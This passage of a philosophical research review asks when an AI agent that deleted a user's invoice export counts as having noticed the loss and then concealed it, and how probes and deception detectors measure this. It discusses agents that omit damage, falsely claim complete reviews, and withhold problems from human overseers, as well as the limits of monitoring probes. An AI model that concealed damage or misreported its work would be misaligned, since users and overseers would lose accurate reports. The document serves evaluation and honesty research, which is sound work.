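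According to Stich, these states lack two features of ordinary beliefs. The first is access, meaning that people who believe something will normally say so when asked, if they are paying attention and have no reason to deceive. The second is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to produce new ones. Suppose your brain uses a certain grammatical rule, and you come to believe that if English has this rule, Chomsky is mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with your beliefs. A linguist who explicitly believed that English has the rule would draw that conclusion.

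An auditor could try something similar on the invoice agent by telling it that Friday's tax filing has to be postponed if any invoices are gone, and then asking only whether the filing can go ahead. Or, if the agent had already admitted losing a calendar, the auditor could ask how many things need restoring. Suppose the agent in C avoided invoices but approved the filing and counted one loss. Its information about the export would then affect a narrow range of behaviour, and Stich would probably call the state subdoxastic. If it postponed the filing and counted two, the information would be much better integrated, although the agent still denied the loss when asked directly. (The auditor would have to make sure that the question hadn't led the agent to work out the loss from its context on the spot.)

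The state in case D may not even qualify as subdoxastic, because the information in it has no known effect on anything. Stored grammar, by contrast, leads people to judge sentences correctly.

Stich allows that people might still call an inaccessible state a belief if some mechanism was actively blocking access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. They would be much more reluctant if the state was inaccessible by nature. Training might create a blocking mechanism, such as the tendency to refuse that seemed to keep Gemma 3 27B from reporting injected concepts. If removing that tendency led the agent in D to admit the loss, without also leading agents in harmless runs to confess, that would be some evidence of a blocked belief. Removing it wouldn't help if the information had never reached the parts of the model that produce the answer.

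Stich also discusses whether a question reveals a belief or creates one. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men saw two nearly identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They usually found the retouched photograph more attractive but couldn't say what was different about it. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief, because the information about the pupils had been isolated until then. Before being asked, a man who had also noticed enlarged earlobes in the retouched photograph wouldn't have concluded that several features were enlarged. Asking people their mother's maiden name is different, because it brings to mind something they already believed.

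This suggests that researchers could investigate admissions such as Antigravity's by testing whether the agent was already combining information about the deletion with other information before the user asked, rather than by studying the admission's wording.

An agent can also have access to information without integrating it into its reasoning. A later blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who would accept a grammatical principle if asked but wouldn't draw any conclusions from it. An agent might likewise admit the loss when asked, then schedule the monthly invoice run as if the export were still there. The post distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states by their connection to conscious experience. That criterion is little help with AI agents because there is no accepted test for whether they have conscious experience.

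### Knowing without believing

Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* retells a counterexample that Colin Radford offered in 1966. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean sincerely says he knows nothing about it, and he needs prompting. Yet he gets some answers right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, while thinking he is only guessing. Radford concluded that Jean knew the year without believing it.

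David Armstrong replied that the example was too unclear to test a theory, and that philosophers should first use better evidence to work out what knowledge and belief are. Defenders of the usual view can also say that Jean believes the date without realising it, since it isn't unusual for people to be wrong about their own minds.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing What You Don't Believe*, put several stories of this kind to ordinary people. One was about Kate, an examinee who correctly answered that Elizabeth died in 1603 but had no confidence in her answer. In every story, a substantial majority said the main character knew the fact. Overall, only 42 of 120 people (35%) said the character believed it. But when the researchers asked a separate group whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, the answers were closer to those about knowing. People may therefore take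 "believe" to imply confidence. If so, the poll supports Radford less strongly than the 35% suggests.

Radford's example is weaker support than it first appears for saying that the invoice agent knows about the damage. Jean may count as knowing because he answers correctly, whereas the agents in C and D answer wrongly. To resemble him, an agent would have to give the right answer while insisting that it didn't have one. An auditor could test for this by telling the agent that one of four folders held the only copy of something important and making it choose. If it chose the invoice folder much more often than it did after the same clean-up on a server with a second copy, it would be doing roughly what Jean did. The detours in case C are a weaker substitute for a correct answer, and case D has no substitute. Still, if Radford is right, an agent's sincere statement that nothing is missing doesn't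 prove that it doesn't know.

### Information for acting and for answering

In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), Ned Block counts a person as having access to information if it is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He distinguishes this kind of access from felt experience, so the definition can apply to an AI agent without assuming that the agent feels anything. He gives speech the least weight of the three uses, partly because animals can have access to information without being able to report it.

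The agent in C could therefore still have access to the loss, even though it denies it. Its information about the loss guides some actions, but that information would also have to be available for reasoning, which an auditor could test with the tax filing. Block would give a correct forced choice less weight than Radford would. People with blindsight guess correctly only when prompted to guess, and Block doesn't count this as access. By the same standard, an agent that could pick out the invoice folder only when forced to choose wouldn't have access to the loss.

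Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that no single list of what an agent believes can describe cases like these. They first compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which is sorted by number. Both contain the same information, but only the reverse book lets a reader quickly find out who has a given number. People's memories can work in the same way. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. A single list of Jack's beliefs would either include his neighbour's name, which wrongly predicts that he can answer both questions, or leave it out, which wrongly predicts that he can answer neither.

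Elga and Rayo therefore describe an agent with an access table, which lists situations and the information available to the agent in each. Here is one for three of the invoice cases:

| Situation | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | No sign of the loss | The export is gone | No sign of the loss |
| Writing the final message | No sign of the loss | No sign of the loss | No sign of the loss |
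| Answering "Did anything go missing?" | The export is gone | No sign of the loss | No sign of the loss |
| Deciding whether the tax filing can go ahead | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In the table, the agent in B can state the loss but shows no sign of acting on it, while the agent in C acts on it but doesn't state it. Elga and Rayo similarly describe two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard, and the other does the reverse. Calling both witnesses "confused" is true but misses the difference between them. Saying that the agents in B and C "partly know" about the invoices would have the same fault.

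An access table predicts an agent's behavior only if we also know the agent's goals. The agent in C might deny the loss because it has no information about it when answering, or because it is hiding what it knows. "No sign of the loss" covers both cases. An auditor could try to tell them apart by removing any reason to hide a loss, for instance by telling the agent that a backup exists and that an admission won't count against it. If admissions then became much more common after damaged runs but not after harmless ones, the agent probably could have used the information in its earlier answers and was withholding it, unless the new wording prompted it to look again.

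The table also doesn't show when the agent worked something out. Elga and Rayo compare this to buying a book from a shop that delivers quickly. The customer may not care whether the shop had the book in stock or printed it to order. But an auditor who wants to know whether the agent in B had registered the loss before it was asked would need other evidence, such as activations recorded before the question.

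Elga and Rayo leave open what mechanism limits an agent's access to information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts their approach with one that explains limited access by how thinkers process their representations. On the second approach, the agent in C might omit the loss because its attention heads never copy the representation used in its planning into its answer. Describing which tasks the information is available for would not show whether this was the reason.

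Elga and Rayo think it is appropriate to say that an agent believes something only if its table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief. They reject the rule that an agent believes the export is gone if that information appears anywhere in its table. A single entry, as in C, is unlikely to be enough.

### Beliefs with no yes-or-no answer

They take this idea from Eric Schwitzgebel, who treats believing something as fitting a pattern. Someone who believes that the invoices are gone will tend to say so, look surprised if they turn up, avoid relying on them and perhaps search for a backup. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that a person can fit such a pattern well enough that it would be wrong to say they lack the belief, but not well enough to say they have it. Gradual forgetting is one example. A man who could once recall the surname of his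 college roommate's best friend may later only recognise it in a list, then recognise it less and less reliably, until he can't recognise it at all. There needn't be a moment when he stopped believing that this was the friend's name.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples, which Elga and Rayo discuss, is closer to case C. Juliet has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but most of her spontaneous reactions are racist. She argues without hesitation and her reactions are consistent, so she isn't undecided. Likewise, the agent in C firmly denies the loss and consistently avoids invoices. For Schwitzgebel, once researchers had described how the agent behaved in all the relevant situations, there would be no further fact about whether it really believed the export was gone.

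On this view, the agent in D doesn't have the belief unless it would behave differently in some situation that nobody has tried. A readout could help researchers predict such behaviour, but it couldn't find the belief, because a belief isn't a thing inside the agent.

Representationalists disagree, because they identify a belief with an internal feature that causes the pattern of behaviour. Moore (2023) defends this position against Schwitzgebel's in-between cases in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, pointing out that people may store beliefs in a variety of formats. The agent in C could then have a definite belief that the export is gone, stored in a format available to its planning but not to its answers. If Moore is right, a readout could in principle find that belief, so the dispute directly affects what interpretability research can hope to achieve.

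### Four standards for language models

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes that a language model's internal representation is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they considered the models' behaviour too limited to reveal beliefs. In 2024, they wrote that language models did no long-term planning and had no robust ways of changing the world. Auditors can study much more behaviour in an agent that deletes folders and then plans around the deletions, so they have less reason to rely on activations alone.

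Accuracy requires the readout to be right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. For agents, these would be questions about obvious losses, not losses that even experts would dispute. Current probes for planted arithmetic errors and wrong tool calls do fairly well by this standard. But accuracy on one set of examples can be misleading, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, may coincide with truth in that set. The probes in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* met the accuracy requirement, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%.

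Coherence requires the readout to give consistent results when someone rewords, negates or combines statements. If it indicates that the model believes "the export is gone", it should also indicate that the model disbelieves "the export is still on the server". An auditor can check this without knowing what happened to the export, which is useful when the damage is uncertain. Researchers mostly haven't tested current error probes this way. The probes classify a whole tool call or calculation as right or wrong, so their scores don't show how they would treat two opposite statements. Passing the test wouldn't be enough to establish belief, because a readout that tracks "most people in the West believe this" could be roughly as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

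Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work on many subjects, such as lost invoices, cancelled meetings and wrong sums. The evidence that error probes can do this is mixed. Probes for wrong tool calls often worked on unfamiliar kinds of error but less well on requests from another data set. Goel and colleagues tested their probes only on arithmetic. Even simple truths may not be represented uniformly, since Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different directions in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement because it makes a representation useful to the people studying it. A probe that fails on calendars is therefore less useful to an auditor, but its failure doesn't show that the agent has no beliefs about the invoices.

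The use criterion requires the representation to guide what the model writes, as a belief would. For example, suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should give worse advice. For most error probes, nobody has shown such an effect. Kumaran and colleagues came closest, but their restoring experiment didn't isolate the direction that their probe used.

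An agent can use information about the damage without being honest about it, since a model that wants to deceive also does better with true beliefs. An agent hiding the loss from its user would rely on the information as much as one trying to recover the invoices. The agent in C at least partly meets the standard of using the information, and the agent in D, as described, doesn't.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time, but think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. This matters for long runs because the agent that noted the danger of the paraffin ointment and confirmed the order three steps later may have believed the ointment was dangerous when it wrote the note but no longer believed it when it confirmed the order.

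### Whose knowledge does a readout find?

These theories all concern what one agent knows, but a language model can write the words of many characters, and to do that well it may have to represent what each of them believes. Keller and Eisenmann review tests of this ability in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In a typical test, a character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the model has to say where the character will look. On 40 tasks written to prevent memorisation, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children.

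Small changes to the task could undo this success. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone would be misled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag, which suggests that the models were worse at inferring what the person could see than at reasoning about beliefs. These models are several generations old and the evidence on them is mixed, but it is enough to make the problem for readouts serious.

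Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a deception detector. They used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge without labelled examples. It searches the activations for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, on the assumption that few features besides the model's knowledge will do so. The researchers proved that the method's scoring rule doesn't justify this assumption, because for any way of sorting statements into two groups, some probe can reproduce the sorting and get a perfect score. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can do this, but their experiments showed that linear probes do find features other than knowledge. When they added the word "banana" to half of the examples and "shed" to the other half, the method often learned to detect which word had been added.

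More importantly for the invoices, when the prompt stated another person's opinion, the method could learn to predict that opinion instead of the truth. The researchers also tested whether the method would find the beliefs of a character whose views were only implied, and got inconsistent results. Most of them are still 90–95% confident that this can happen, and one is 75% confident. Their main model, Chinchilla, had been trained only to predict text, so it may not have had a settled assistant character whose knowledge the method could find.

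In the invoice runs, a model might represent the beliefs of the user, who thinks the export is safe, or of an auditor who will later read the commands. The signal that a probe detects in case D could be part of the model's representation of what the auditor would conclude. If so, the assistant might not be lying when it says nothing is missing, just as a detective in a novel can be sincerely wrong about a murder even though the novelist knows who did it.

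Whether the information belongs to the assistant matters because an omission is dishonest only if the speaker believes something that the report leaves out or contradicts. If it doesn't belong to the assistant, the report in case D is a mistake rather than a lie. It may still be a serious failure. A novel's readers know that the detective is fictional, but the user relies on the assistant's report and may have no other way to learn about the loss.

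Case C gives better grounds for saying the information is the assistant's own. The same character that denies the loss also chooses the steps, and its choices depend on the information, which a probe alone can't show.

Researchers could test whose belief a probe tracks by using runs in which the user and the assistant should believe different things. In some runs, the user would confidently say that the export was safe although the commands showed that it was gone. In others, the user would wrongly believe that it was gone. If the probe's output matched the user's opinion, the probe would be detecting the model's representation of the user's belief. Separating the assistant's belief from that of an imagined auditor who has read the same commands is much harder, since the two would usually agree. Farquhar and colleagues tried to find a property that belongs only to an agent's own knowledge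 and failed. They would be more optimistic if someone showed that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters they simulate.

### Where the theories agree and disagree

Most of the theories would not count the agent in case D as knowing about the damage. Stich, Block, Elga and Rayo, and Schwitzgebel all connect belief or access to what an agent can do with information, and nobody has seen the agent in D use the information it has. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use leads to the same result. Only a version of Dretske's theory without its requirement of belief would count the agent as knowing. A representationalist could suspend judgement until researchers found out what the decoded state does. Further tests might still show that D belongs under another case, for example if the agent postponed the tax filing or admitted the loss once it had no reason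 to hide it.

The theories also agree that the agent in C has something that an agent with an ordinary oversight lacks, but they describe it differently. Elga and Rayo would say the agent can use the information to choose its steps but perhaps not to answer questions. Stich would ask how many other conclusions the agent can draw from the information. Schwitzgebel would say the agent is in between believing and not believing, while a representationalist would expect a definite answer about whether it believes, depending on what it has stored.

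Block, Stich and Schwitzgebel would disagree most about an agent that avoided invoices, postponed the tax filing, counted the export among the things to restore and still denied that anything was missing. Block could say that the agent had access to the loss, because he doesn't require speech for access. Stich would first ask whether something was preventing the agent from admitting the loss. Schwitzgebel could call it an in-between case, because people expect someone who believes that files are gone to say so when asked.

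## Is "detected but not disclosed" well defined?

To count disclosure failures, an auditor needs a test of whether the agent detected the damage, and theories of knowledge differ on what that test should be. Damage might count as detected when a readout can recover it from the agent's activations (decodable), when information about it changes what the agent does (used), when the agent admits it in response to some question (elicitable), or when the agent writes it in its reasoning text (stated). These four tests give different results for most of the invoice cases, so "detected but not disclosed" has no definite meaning until someone says which test applies.

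### Four definitions applied to four cases

| Case | Decodable | Used | Elicitable | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes the loss in its reasoning text | Disclosure failure | Disclosure failure | Not tested | Disclosure failure |
| B: admits the loss when asked | Not tested | Not tested | Disclosure failure | Detection failure |
| C: denies the loss but avoids invoices | Disclosure failure | Disclosure failure | Detection failure | Detection failure |
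| D: denies the loss, and only a probe signals it | Disclosure failure | Detection failure | Detection failure | Detection failure |

Only case A gets the same verdict under every applicable test. Nobody ran a probe in case A, but the agent could hardly have written that the folder held the invoices unless its activations contained that information. The information also affected at least one action, writing that sentence. The verdict on case C under "used" assumes that removing the information stops the agent from avoiding invoices. The verdict on case D could change if someone found an effect nobody has looked for yet.

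Each definition also depends partly on the auditor's judgement. Even for "stated", somebody must decide whether a passage states the loss. Zhou and colleagues had two AI judges read what SEAM's agents wrote before placing harmful orders. The judges agreed on 92–100% of the DeepSeek runs but only 70–85% of the other models' harmful runs. "Elicitable" depends on which questions the auditor tries, and a question can cause the recognition it is meant to detect, as with SEAM's agents.

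### One set of runs, three rates

In an invented example, an auditor collects 1,000 runs in which an agent caused damage and didn't mention it in its report. The reasoning text notes the damage in 120 runs, the agent admits it in 310 when asked, and a probe flags it in 520. Depending on which of these counts as detection, the rate of disclosure failure is 12%, 31% or 52%, and the rate of detection failure is 88%, 69% or 48%. The example has no figure for "used" because measuring that would take experiments on the activations.

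A developer who quotes 12% and a critic who quotes 52% could be describing the same transcripts. Counting a run as detected whenever any test is positive doesn't produce an agreed figure either, because the total could be anywhere from 520 to 950, depending on how much the results overlap.

The probe will have made mistakes, and there is a standard correction for an imperfect detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems, credits it to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It needs the detector's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in two steps. If θ is the true share, the share that the detector flags is

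p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate is (0.52 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.32/0.65, or about 49%.

That is close to 52%, but what it measures depends on how the auditor measured sensitivity and specificity. The obvious way is to plant losses in some runs, leave others harmless and count how often the probe is right in each group. The formula then estimates the share of runs that contain damage. The auditor collected only damaged runs, so the true share in this sample is 100% and the 49% estimate is badly wrong. A probe that catches 85% of damage should have flagged about 850 of these runs, but it flagged only 520. This suggests that damage is harder to detect in runs where the agent never reports it, perhaps because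 the probe had learned to rely on agents' remarks about the damage.

The 49% figure is the share of runs in which the agent noticed the damage only if the probe flags those runs with probability 0.85 and leaves the other runs unflagged with probability 0.80. Nobody has an independent record of what agents noticed, which would be needed to measure either probability. If the true values were 0.95 and 0.55, the same 520 flags would mean that agents noticed the damage in 14% of runs. If they were 0.65 and 0.95, the share would be 78%.

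*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction requires examples whose true labels are known. An auditor could create some clear negatives by having the agent cause damage that leaves no trace in anything it reads. Clear positives are harder to find, because even in the best candidates, runs like case A, a probe might only be detecting what the agent wrote about the loss. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the same objection to using reasoning text to label deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They also considered training a known belief into a model, but concluded that researchers would have to check that the training had worked, using the same uncertain methods they use for any other belief.

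The correction does work for the 12%, because people can read the reasoning text and determine whether it mentions the loss, and it may make a large difference there. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor agents handling transactions, estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29–56% when the judge misses most defects, though it offers these figures only to illustrate scale.

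Now suppose a much better probe flags every damaged run and no harmless one. It would flag all 1,000 runs, and there would be nothing to correct. Every omission would then count as a disclosure failure and none as a detection failure, even though the agents and their reports had not changed. The probe might have achieved this by combining the deletion command with "0 invoices found", whether or not the agent ever combined them.

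### How published schemes deal with noticing

Some recent scoring schemes avoid the problem by not scoring what the agent noticed. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks that ran into faults, such as a missing file or a refused permission, and recorded whether the agent planned, attempted, executed and reported each unsafe thing it did. The final reports omitted 41.0% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours that agents carried out. A written plan, such as the invoice agent's plan to delete the folder, shows that the agent intended the action but not that it recognised the harm.

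*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared each final response with the record of what the agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, at least one file had never entered the agent's context. Agents admitted the gap in 19.6% of those runs, omitted it in 27.5% and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Models misled in different ways: Claude Opus 5 never omitted a gap but made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, while Grok-4.6 omitted the gap in 54 of 82 and made a false claim in 8. Counting only detection and disclosure failures would hide this difference, which matters because "nothing was lost" discourages a user from checking, while "I freed the space" leaves open whether data was lost. The method suits unread files better than lost invoices, because a transcript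 can establish whether an agent opened a file, whereas the invoice loss has to be inferred from two separate lines.

Other schemes do grade awareness, but only by what the agent writes. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions, background or tool descriptions in tasks and examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had completed unaltered. They graded each run by the strongest doubt the model expressed and separately labeled what it did at the first error. The model expressed no doubt in 27 of the 30 runs. They summarize the grades by saying that agents "rarely notice that their inputs are wrong", but in some of those 27 runs the model may have registered a problem without writing it down.

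*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses more careful wording. It examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them from Who&When, and records how the agents responded to any evidence against the error that led to the failure. Such evidence appeared before the failure in 68 runs. Agents acted on it in 7, acknowledged it and carried on in 19, and received it but never mentioned it in 41. A transcript can show that an agent never mentioned something. The counts are less certain, because Claude did the annotation and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human readers.

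They also found that a content filter stopped the agent in charge in 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs, and that in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed an answer no agent had written. An omission from such an answer is neither a detection failure nor a disclosure failure.

### Keep, qualify or replace the division

The strongest reason to keep the two categories is that a developer mostly wants to know whether to work on checking or on reporting. Suppose the developer defines "detected" as "admits it when asked". In the invented example, a routine question at the end of each run would reveal 310 losses, and a separate checker could look for the other 690. Some of those 690 runs would contain decodable information about the loss, so they are arguably in the wrong category. But the checker would find those losses anyway, so misclassifying them would matter little.

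*Avalon-M1* (2026) illustrates the difference between detecting a problem and disclosing it. Its developers trained groups of agents with shared rewards and tested them on situations such as pressure to approve a dangerous product. Agents mostly kept writing to one another that these situations were wrong, but in two of three tests they became less likely to report them to humans as training went on. Teaching these agents to recognise problems would not have helped, because they mostly did so already. The developers suggest that reporting fell because training had never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the group, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

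However, fixing one definition has a serious drawback if anyone is judged by the resulting rate. If "detected" means "admits it when asked", an agent that always denies damage has no disclosure failures, so the models that researchers trained to keep a secret would get a perfect score. If it means "stated in the reasoning text", a developer can lower the rate by training the model to write less. Any fixed definition that relies on the agent's words gives a better score to an agent that admits less, and if the definition relies on a probe, the rate depends on how good the probe is.

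A more modest proposal is to keep the division but always name the test, as in "agents admitted 31% of unreported losses when asked". This takes little effort and would stop readers from comparing 12% with 52%. For a probe, the description would have to include its training data and threshold, since a lower threshold flags more runs. The risk is that summaries will drop the qualification, as *AgentPerturb* did when it summarised unexpressed doubt as failure to notice.

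The third option is to drop "detected" and publish a profile, which lists each run's result on every test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for two tests. Its researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which capabilities various queries call for, and trained probes to read the same thing from its activations. The probes were entirely right on 94.02% of queries and the model's own answers on 68.04%, while the model was right and the probes wrong on 3.6%. It follows that both were right on about 64%, only the probes on about 30%, and neither on about 2%. The two overall scores alone wouldn't reveal how rarely the model knew something the probes missed. (The model saw only four examples, so some of the 30% may reflect the probes' training.)

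A profile can also show when another signal is more informative than the activations. Xia and colleagues compared several ways to predict whether a model would fail to produce a word. The variety among the model's sampled answers and the probability it gave to its own answer being correct both predicted failure better than a probe did. Researchers using only the probe might have underestimated how much information the model's outputs contained.

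Profiles are hard to obtain because they require access to activations, which outside auditors usually lack. Asking the agent a question also changes the rest of the run, so each test may need its own copy of the run. Goel and colleagues included a separate condition in their arithmetic experiment to test whether asking for a confidence score altered the model's behaviour.

Anyone who publishes a rate should at least name the test behind it. A profile is worth the effort when the result will guide training or support an accusation of dishonesty. Two categories are enough for a developer's first guess at a remedy, as long as nobody has trained the agent to deny damage.

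### Matching remedies to profiles

Suppose that 95 of the 120 agents that noted the damage also admit it when asked, and that the probe flags 280 runs in which the agent neither notes nor admits it. The 1,000 invented runs then divide like this:

| Test results | Runs | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text notes the damage | 120 | Honesty training, if the note was still available when the agent wrote its report |
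| No note, but the agent admits the damage when asked | 215 | A routine question before the final message, or a lower reporting threshold |
| No note and no admission, but the probe flags the run | 280 | A lower reporting threshold or better routing |
| Nothing on any test | 385 | Better checking |

Changing the prompt can improve checking. Zhou and colleagues added one sentence telling DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting. Harmful orders fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning text and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 5.4 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. This was a better result than Kraishan got by telling agents to check their tools' results, but many harmful orders remained. A separate checker may do more. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents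 had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures they studied, although they didn't rerun the agents to test this.

Some protections work regardless of what the agent noticed. Kaya and colleagues used scripts, with no agent involved, to reproduce common database mistakes. They found that the minimum backup set-up recommended by the makers of four relational databases undid every loss of protected records. For the invoices, a program could compare the server before and after the clean-up and show the user what was missing, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the agent's report.

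For the 280 flagged runs, comparing the agent's output scores for YES and NO, as Villuri and colleagues did, would show whether to lower the threshold or improve the routing. Agents can differ greatly in how often they declare failure. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent failed 248 and declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent failed 71 and never declared failure. The paper concludes that greater capability removed the agent's "willingness to report trouble", but the two agents use different models, and the stronger one may not have recognised its failures.

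If the scores don't separate the runs, a lower threshold will mostly produce false alarms. The developer then has to improve the routing, the path by which information gets from the activations to the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a problem in a small Qwen model, where the direction for stated confidence was at right angles to the direction for accuracy. Making that model report whenever its stated confidence fell below some level would not reliably pick out its errors. One simple way to improve routing would be to have the agent write down, straight after each deletion, what the deleted files might have contained.

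Honesty training best suits the 120 runs with a note, but a missing report can also have a mundane cause. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), four trained agents omitted every violation report their rules required, 150 out of 150 in one set of tests, although about 24% of their training steps contained such a report. Possible explanations include an imbalance between output fields, the position of the report in the output and a programming error, but the researchers haven't established which is right. More honesty training would not fix a programming error.

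### When to speak of concealment

"Concealment" implies that the agent left the damage out of its report because of what the reader would otherwise believe. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from animal research that helps separate concealment from other misleading behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently if the opponent could see the cards.

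An auditor could apply the poker player's test to the invoice agent by varying how likely the user is to discover the loss. If the agent reports the loss only to users who are about to open the folder, "concealment" starts to be a fair description. If it omits the loss for everyone, it may just be in the habit of writing cheerful summaries. Mentioning the folder might itself prompt the agent to look again, so the auditor would also want evidence from before the report, such as a note in the reasoning text about what the user might discover.

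Case A doesn't meet this standard as it stands, since the agent may have lost its note, as one did with the paraffin ointment. In case C, the agent may have avoided invoices to conceal something, or only because commands were failing. Nothing in case D justifies calling it concealment.

Blame for the damage is a separate matter, because people can be at fault for what they failed to notice. An accountant who never checked the invoice count would still be blamed for missing that it was zero. With an agent, much of the responsibility lies with whoever let it delete files without a backup. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents by where the interaction between people and agents broke down, without considering what the agent had noticed. It found that what users could see, stop and undo depended heavily on how people had set the agent up.
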